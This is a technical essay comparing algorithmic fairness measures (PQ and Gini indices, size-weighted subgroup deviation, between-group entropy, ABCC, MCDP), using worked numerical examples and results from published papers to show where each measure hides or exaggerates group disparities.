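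The results are mostly graphs of accuracy or prediction error against unfairness, with one curve per method. The curves for the PQ index looked much like those for the maximum pairwise difference. In classification, for example, LinearPost had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on both measures. The patterns also changed little when the Gini index replaced the PQ index, or when a mean or a sum replaced the maximum over labels.

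This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Adult, COMPAS and HSLS each have only two groups, and with two groups the PQ index is a rescaled ratio. If a method closes the gap without changing the general level of the rates much, the difference and the ratio both approach equality, so their curves will look alike. Only Enem, ACSIncome and the law school data have groups between the highest and lowest rates. Comparing the curves by eye also makes it hard to tell how often the measures would choose different models. There would be little reason to switch measures if they always chose the same model.

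### Experiments with many groups

The experiments with more groups are more informative. In one simulation, Sheng and colleagues divided 100,000 people into an increasing number of groups. They spaced the share of each group with a given label evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, so the largest gap in shares stayed at 0.4. For a model without a fairness constraint, the PQ index fell as the number of groups grew, but the maximum pairwise difference didn't change.

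This follows from the formulas. If the model's selection rates matched those shares, the PQ index would be 0.168 with two groups and 0.095 with five, and it would approach 0.067 as the number of groups increased. The worst-off group would still have a rate of 0.1 and the best-off 0.5. The index falls because a smaller proportion of the groups is near either extreme. That is reasonable to measure, but a lower index doesn't mean the group at 0.1 is any better off.

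With many groups, the methods for reducing bias kept lowering the PQ index but had an inconsistent effect on the maximum pairwise difference. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the methods balanced most groups but failed for a few, and that these failures had "only a minimal impact on the sparsity-based measure". They present this as evidence that the methods work as measured by the PQ index. But a fairness audit should find the few groups for which the methods failed.

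The other experiment divided the Adult data by gender, then by gender and race, then by gender, race and two to five age bands, which gave between 2 and 50 groups. This time both measures rose as the groups became finer. With 50 groups, the maximum pairwise difference sometimes took extreme values, such as for LinearPost with a very strict tolerance, while the PQ index was more stable. Some of these 50 groups had no members with one of the labels.

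Stability is an advantage if the extreme values come from tiny groups. The test set had about 9,800 people, or fewer than 200 per group on average, and the rarest combinations must have had far fewer. However, the PQ index plays down an extreme rate even when it reflects unfair treatment rather than chance.

### One group among fifty

Suppose a model selects 10% of one group and 50% of every other group. The table shows how the scores change with the number of groups.

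| Groups | Maximum pairwise difference | Min-max ratio | Gini index | PQ index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

With 50 groups, the Gini index is 0.016, about the same as for two groups with rates of 47% and 50%. Rejecting every member of the disadvantaged group would raise it only to 0.02. In general, when one group has a lower rate than many others with equal rates, the Gini index is roughly the relative gap divided by the number of groups.

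Chance alone can produce a higher score. Suppose each of the 50 groups has 100 people and a true rate of 50%. The model is fair, but its observed Gini index would average about 0.055. If one group's true rate were 10% instead, that average would rise only to about 0.070. The average maximum pairwise difference would rise from about 0.22 to 0.51, which is much easier to notice.

Developers can also improve a Gini score without changing the model, by regrouping people. With two groups at 0.1 and 0.5, the Gini index is 0.333. Splitting the better-treated group into 49 subgroups, each with a rate of 0.5, reduces it to 0.016. Splitting groups can never lower the maximum pairwise difference. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that merging groups can be abused too. In their example, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a corrected Gini index of 0.25, and merging the two groups with 5 errors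 reduces it to zero. They recommend reporting the grouping variables and group sizes with every Gini score.

One can defend dilution because the index is supposed to describe the whole population. If only one of 50 groups is disadvantaged, most pairs of groups are equal, and a low score for overall inequality is accurate. A government tracking incomes across 50 regions might want such a score. But laws against discrimination protect people in each group, and a company couldn't excuse rejecting nearly everyone from one group by pointing out that it treats the other 49 equally. An auditor who uses the Gini index would still need to check the lowest rate separately.

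### Averaging away errors in equalized odds

For equalized odds, Sheng and colleagues first reduce each group's performance to one number, then compute the index from those numbers. In their main definition for classifiers, that number is the average of the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

This average can hide large differences. Suppose one group has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, while another has rates of 0.7 and 0.3. Both averages are 0.5, so the index is zero. Yet the second group's false negative and false positive rates are both three times the first's. The usual equalized odds difference is 0.2.

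In a more extreme case, the model makes perfect predictions for one group (rates of 1 and 0) and its predictions for the other are coin tosses (0.5 and 0.5). The averages are still equal, so the score is still perfect. Sheng and colleagues criticize statistical parity for allowing accurate predictions for one group and random ones for another. Their version of equalized odds has the same weakness because the average of the two rates is the selection rate a group would have if half its members were actual positives.

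They cite Alghamdi and colleagues for the averaging, but that paper does something different. It takes the absolute gap in true positive rates and the absolute gap in false positive rates, then averages the gaps:

(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) / 2 = 0.2.

Absolute gaps can't cancel out, so this formula gives zero only if both rates are equal.

Replacing the false positive rate with one minus that rate would catch both examples, but it would miss others, such as one group with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 and another with 0.7 and 0.1. The simplest repair is to compute the index separately for each error rate. Sheng and colleagues also tried other performance measures, including accuracy and AUROC, which reflects how well a model ranks positives above negatives. On HSLS, the original model already looked fair by AUROC, so there was no trade-off to observe. The choice of performance measure can therefore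 matter more than the choice between an index and a maximum.

### Rates near zero

Both indices are sensitive to very small rates because they compare rates by division. Like the min-max ratio, they are undefined if every rate is zero. Diao and colleagues note that a list of zeros could arguably be called either sparse or evenly spread.

Sheng and colleagues found that very small values made some of their results erratic, for example on COMPAS and the law school data. They fixed this by replacing each value w with e^w before computing the index. This makes every value positive and restores the smooth curves they expected.

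The transformation also brings back the problem the indices were meant to solve. For rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the transformed values are 1.010 and 1.020, and the Gini index falls from 0.167 to 0.0025. Rates of 0.50 and 0.51 now give 0.0025 as well. For any two groups, the ratio of the transformed values is e^(−M), where M is the difference between the original rates, so the transformed index depends only on the maximum pairwise difference. With more groups, it still depends on the middle ones, but it no longer has Scaling or Rising Tide.

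Small values cause even more trouble in regression, where Sheng and colleagues compute the share of each group with a prediction at or below every possible cut-off. They then apply the index to the shares at each cut-off and keep the highest result. If one group has predicted salaries of 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand and the other has 21, 31, 41 and 51 thousand, the shares at a cut-off of 20 thousand are 0.25 and 0. The Gini index is then 0.5, the highest possible value for two groups, although their predictions are only a thousand apart.

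The same thing happens with almost any data. When the cut-off is the lowest prediction in the sample, one group has a positive share and all the others have zero, unless there is a tie. Taken literally, the definition gives nearly every regression model the worst possible score. Sheng and colleagues' published curves resemble those for the usual measure, so their code presumably avoids this problem, perhaps by trying fewer cut-offs. The exponential transform would also avoid it, but with two groups it would produce the same ranking as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which the index is meant to replace. Sheng and colleagues also define a version that adds up the index over all cut-offs instead of taking its highest value, which gives the lowest predictions less influence.

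### What Sheng and colleagues concede

Sheng and colleagues list the instability near zero as a limitation and call for better remedies than the exponential transform. They also say more work is needed to identify practical situations where their measures would be preferable to the maximum pairwise difference. In their ethics statement, they warn that carelessly optimizing for sparsity could neglect small or marginalized groups, as the example with 50 groups suggests.

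They are less cautious about training, describing the maximum pairwise difference as "non-optimizable" and their own measures as easy to build into a model's objective. The PQ index is smoother because every group's rate affects it, and this could make training easier. But the reduction and LinearPost, which they tested, already train or adjust models under limits on differences between groups. They leave developing training methods based on the PQ index to future work, so there is no evidence yet that such methods would produce fairer models.

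## Measures that use group sizes or whole score distributions

The Gini and PQ indices weight every group equally, so a group of ten people can affect the result as much as a group of ten thousand. The maximum pairwise difference does not account for group sizes either, and it uses only the decisions made at one cut-off, even if the model gives everyone a score. Several measures use group sizes or the whole distribution of scores.

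### Weighting each group by its size

Suppose a population is evenly split by gender and by race, and a classifier selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. It selects 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, respond to such cases by checking a very large number of subgroups. They can't check every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the "group" of people it misclassified. They therefore limit how auditors may define subgroups, and they discount small ones:

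size-weighted deviation = group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate|.

A classifier passes if no subgroup's result exceeds a tolerance γ. For false positive rates, the share counts only the group's actual negatives.

The overall rate is the average of the rates inside and outside the group, weighted by the group's share α and the remaining share 1 − α. The size-weighted deviation therefore also equals α × (1 − α) × |rate inside − rate outside|, which is at most 0.25.

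Here is the result for a model that selects 10% of one group and 50% of everyone else:

| Share of population in the disadvantaged group | Maximum pairwise difference | Size-weighted deviation | Extra selections per 10,000 people to reach the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.1000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.0360 | 360 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.0040 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 4 |

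When the small group makes up 1% of the population, the size-weighted deviation is the same as for two equal halves of the population with selection rates of 50.0% and 48.4%. In both cases, about 40 people per 10,000 miss out, so someone who wants to help as many people as possible has no reason to fix one before the other. But a member of the small group has a fifth of everyone else's chance of selection, and the group's small size does not lessen that disadvantage for them.

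Foulds and colleagues make this objection in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). In their example, the rates are 0.8 for a majority and 0.1 for a minority, and the size-weighted measure makes this gap look more acceptable as the minority shrinks. Their ratio-based alternative, differential fairness, doesn't change. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

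Kearns and colleagues defend weighting by group size mainly on statistical grounds. If a group makes up a share α of a sample of n people, the standard error of its rate r is about √(r(1 − r)/(αn)). Multiplying by α turns this into √(αr(1 − r)/n), which shrinks as the group gets smaller. Chance results in tiny groups therefore can't dominate the score the way they can dominate the maximum pairwise difference.

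This is a good reason to discount groups with few people in the data, but a group that is a small share of the population can still have many people in the data. In a data set of a million people, a 1% group has 10,000 members, which is enough to estimate its rate accurately, yet the formula still multiplies its deviation by 0.01. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* fits the statistical argument better. It counts a group's disparity as zero if the confidence interval includes zero, so a small group's disparity can count once there is enough evidence for it.

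Choosing γ is also difficult. Ferrara and colleagues point out that weighting by size doesn't remove the need for a threshold, and *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) calls the weighted result hard for a decision maker to interpret. With many groups, the weighted result can be tiny however the model treats them. If there are 1,000 equally large groups, and the model selects everyone in half of them and nobody in the rest, each group's result is only 0.0005. The measure from Kearns and colleagues would detect this only if the rejected groups had something in common that defined a larger subgroup. The 2022 paper suggests separate limits on how far a group's rate may deviate and on how much of the population may face a larger deviation, which seems clearer than multiplying the two together.

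Kearns and colleagues tested their method on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. Their subgroups were all those that a linear rule could pick out from 18 attributes, mostly about race. About 70% of the communities did not have high crime rates, so always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. On the training data, their models had an error of about 21% with no measured unfairness and 12% with a size-weighted deviation of 0.025 in false positive rates. A limit of 0.025 lets the false positive rate deviate by 0.07 for a subgroup containing half of the low-crime communities, and by 0.71 for a subgroup containing 5% of them.

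### The between-group part of generalized entropy

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply an inequality index to individuals instead of groups. Each person i receives a benefit bᵢ. For statistical parity, this is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. With n people and a mean benefit of μ, the version of generalized entropy they use is

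generalized entropy = (1/2n) × sum of [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The total splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. To get the between-group part, replace everyone's benefit with their group's average:

between-group entropy = ½ × sum over groups of [share of population × (group's rate / overall rate − 1)²].

When groups are equally large, between-group entropy ranks models exactly as the PQ index does, because both depend only on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Smaller groups count for less when group sizes differ. For example, with rates of 10% and 50%, between-group entropy is 0.22 if the groups are equally large but 0.003 if the disadvantaged group is 1% of the population.

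A developer can lower the Gini and PQ indices by splitting a well-treated group into many subgroups. Weighting groups by size fixes this fault. Speicher and colleagues prove that splitting groups never lowers between-group entropy, which uses such weights.

They illustrate the effect of group size with two classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 0.8 for one group and 0.6 for the other. Group A has 70% of the actual negatives and group B has 30%. Between-group entropy is 0.06 when A has the higher rate and 0.04 when B does. The variance is the same in both cases, so the second score is lower only because fewer people are misclassified overall, which raises the mean benefit.

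The split also lets us compare inequality between groups with inequality among individuals. For the bank that preselects mortgage applicants, total entropy is 0.72 and the between-group part is 0.005. Speicher and colleagues found a similar pattern on COMPAS, using a benefit of 0 for a false negative, 1 for a correct prediction and 2 for a false positive. As they varied a logistic regression's cut-off, total entropy reached about 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01.

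These low shares aren't very reassuring. The bank's total is high because some applicants are selected and others aren't, which is true of any selection process. Speicher and colleagues got a more useful result by constraining racial differences in false negative rates. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose, and over part of the range total inequality rose too. A model can thus become fairer between groups while treating individuals less equally. Speicher and colleagues accept that there may be legal reasons to focus on groups anyway.

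Between-group entropy is scale-invariant only in the benefit. For false positive rates, the benefit is defined as *not* being wrongly classified, so rates of 1% and 2% become benefits of 0.99 and 0.98. With groups of equal size, the entropy is 0.000013, which is lower than the 0.00005 for false positive rates of 50% and 51%. An auditor concerned about large ratios between low error rates would have to put the error rates themselves into the formula.

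### Equal at one cut-off, unequal at another

Many classifiers give each person a score between 0 and 1 and select those above a cut-off. Suppose a lender's model produces these scores:

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 40% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, and the maximum pairwise difference is zero. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.7, it approves 10% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. At 0.3, it would approve 90% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, so the advantage switches to group 1. Comparing average scores wouldn't reveal these differences, because both groups average 0.5.

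In *Retiring ΔDP*, where "ΔDP" means the difference in selection rates or in average scores, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that cut-offs often change in practice. For example, a college may have more places one year than the next, and a doctor may use a lower cut-off for a patient with a family history of a disease. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) uses "strong demographic parity" for the requirement that scores be independent of group, which guarantees equal selection rates at every cut-off.

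### The area between two groups' curves

Han and colleagues propose two measures that are zero only if the groups have identical score distributions. The more useful one is the area between cumulative distribution curves, or ABCC. If F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of each group with a score of t or less, then

ABCC = ∫ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1.

The quantity inside the integral is the difference in selection rates at cut-off t, so ABCC is the average difference over all cut-offs. For the lender, the difference is 0.3 at cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and zero elsewhere. The two ranges have a combined width of 0.4, so ABCC is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

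One can also get the same number by ranking the members of each group by score, pairing people of equal rank, and averaging the differences between their scores. Mathematicians call this number the 1-Wasserstein distance. *RECAST* (2026) also computes it separately for actual positives and actual negatives, which extends the idea to equalized odds.

Their other measure, ABPC, is the area between the groups' probability density curves. It is twice the total variation distance that Dwork and colleagues used, so it runs from 0 to 2. ABPC doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scores 0.500 and everyone in the other scores 0.501, ABPC is 2, its worst possible value, while ABCC is 0.001. This probably explains one of Han and colleagues' results on the Adult income data. Adversarial training, which penalizes a model if a second network can predict people's gender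 from its output, cut the difference in selection rates from 0.218 to 0.003 but lowered ABPC only from 0.99 to 0.88, and ABPC varied widely between runs.

They compared an ordinary neural network with one trained to equalize average scores and one trained adversarially. The results for gender on US employment data, averaged over ten runs, show what the area measures add:

| | Ordinary | Equalized averages | Adversarial |
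| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 81.6% | 77.7% |
| Difference in selection rates | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Difference in average scores | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| ABCC | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| ABPC | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The two debiased models are about equally fair by the usual differences, and the one with equalized averages is much more accurate, but it is over three times as unfair by ABCC. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated how much accuracy is lost by making models fair. That follows if one wants parity at every cut-off. A company that will only ever use one cut-off would give up four percentage points of accuracy for very little gain in fairness.

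ABCC also gives cut-offs that nobody would use as much weight as the rest. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) instead measures the area only over scores relevant to a decision, such as those of the people most likely to receive a limited resource. In its experiments, developers could often reduce this narrower area substantially without making the model worse at ranking people in that range.

For more than two groups, Han and colleagues average over all pairs of groups. If many pairs are equal, the average can understate one group's disadvantage. Taking the largest pairwise area instead would avoid this.

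### The largest gap at any cut-off

An average over cut-offs can hide a severe gap at one of them. Suppose a fraud model gives everyone in one group a score of 0.01 and everyone in another a score of 0.02. ABCC is only 0.01, but at a cut-off of 0.015 the model flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Models of rare events often give low scores to nearly everyone, so this weakness matters most for such models.

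Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, propose looking for the worst cut-off:

MCDP(ε) = max over y of [min over t within ε of y of |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|].

The name stands for "maximal cumulative ratio disparity along varying predictions' neighborhood", but the formula subtracts shares instead of dividing them. With ε = 0, the measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the usual parity measure for regression. With a positive ε, it ignores gaps that disappear if the cut-off moves slightly. For the lender, the measure is 0.3 for any ε below 0.1.

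MCDP, however, doesn't show how widespread a gap is. A difference of 0.3 that occurs only at cut-offs between 0.50 and 0.55 gives the same MCDP(0) as one that occurs everywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, while ABCC is 0.015 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. The two measures also disagreed about two real models that Jin and colleagues trained on the Adult data:

| | ABCC | MCDP(0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
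| FairMixup, an earlier method | 0.066 | 0.240 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.072 | 0.136 |

FairMixup has a slightly smaller average gap, but at its worst cut-off the groups' selection rates differ by 24 percentage points. Which model is fairer depends on whether anyone might use that cut-off.

Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation for a software library, describes both kinds of measure for regression. It counts a model as fair if the maximum difference is at most 0.1, or, when area is used, if the area is at most 0.075. Under these limits, both models would pass on area and fail on maximum difference.

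Jin and colleagues also trained models to minimize each quantity, choosing the fairest version that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks positives above negatives. These are the results for gender on Adult and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model predicts whether people labelled a face "attractive":

| Quantity minimized | Adult: ABCC | Adult: MCDP(0) | CelebA: ABCC | CelebA: MCDP(0) |
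| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.189 | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.549 |
| Difference in average scores | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.364 |
| ABCC | 0.078 | 0.212 | 0.157 | 0.289 |
| MCDP(0) | 0.061 | 0.115 | 0.160 | 0.231 |

Training on the maximum, MCDP(0), reduced the maximum most. It also reduced ABCC about as much as training on ABCC did, or more, partly because ABCC is an average and so can't exceed MCDP(0). Average precision on Adult fell from 76.8% to 73.9%.

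The choice of ε can determine whether a model appears fair. For a FairMixup model on bank marketing data, MCDP fell from 0.118 at ε = 0 to 0.084 at 0.01, 0.055 at 0.05 and 0.013 at 0.1. Jin and colleagues consider the first figure misleading because it comes from many people with scores near 0.02. But if the bank set its cut-off there, the groups' selection rates would differ by that much. In the fraud example, an ε of only 0.005 reduces MCDP from 1 to 0. Jin and colleagues recommend reporting several values of ε. Stating which cut-offs are plausible would also help.

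Taking the largest difference over every cut-off also inflates the result more through sampling noise than using a single cut-off does. With 100 people from each of two groups and a perfectly fair model, the expected MCDP(0) is about 0.12, compared with 0.06 for the difference at a single cut-off that selects half of each group.

For predictions such as salaries, the size of the gap may matter more than the share of people affected. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) compares people of equal rank and can limit either the average gap in their predictions or the gap at every rank. In the earlier example, two four-person groups have the same predicted salaries, except that one group's highest is 500 thousand instead of 50 thousand. The average gap is 112.5 thousand and the largest is 450 thousand.

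### Which measures respond to low rates?

Most of these measures do not address the problem of low rates, because they still subtract one rate from another. The table compares them for two groups of equal size and a model whose only scores are 0 and 1, so every cut-off gives the same selection rates.

| Measure | Scale-invariant? | Rates of 1% and 2% | Rates of 50% and 51% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
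| Size-weighted deviation | No | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Between-group entropy | Yes | 0.056 | 0.00005 |
| ABCC | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ABPC | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MCDP(0) | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case KL divergence | No | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |

Han and colleagues describe ABPC as "invariant", and Jin and colleagues prove a similar property for MCDP(0). In both cases, relabelling the scores doesn't change the result. For example, replacing every score with its square leaves both measures the same. This property is useful, and ABCC lacks it, but it is different from being unchanged when every group's selection rate is multiplied by the same number.

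The bottom row shows the largest KL divergence between any two groups, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest for models with continuous outputs. To compute KL divergence, an auditor divides how common each member's score is in their own group by how common it is in the other group, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the first group's members. Because the measure uses ratios, it is about 20 times higher for the low rates than for the middling ones, although it isn't fully scale-invariant. It is infinite if some members of one group have a score that nobody in the other group has, so an auditor has to smooth the data first.

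An auditor who cares about both low rates and changing cut-offs could instead calculate the min-max ratio at each cut-off the operator might use. For the lender, this gives 0.67 at a cut-off of 0.3, 1 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.7. The range has to exclude cut-offs so strict that only a handful of people pass, because the ratio will then be close to zero by chance.
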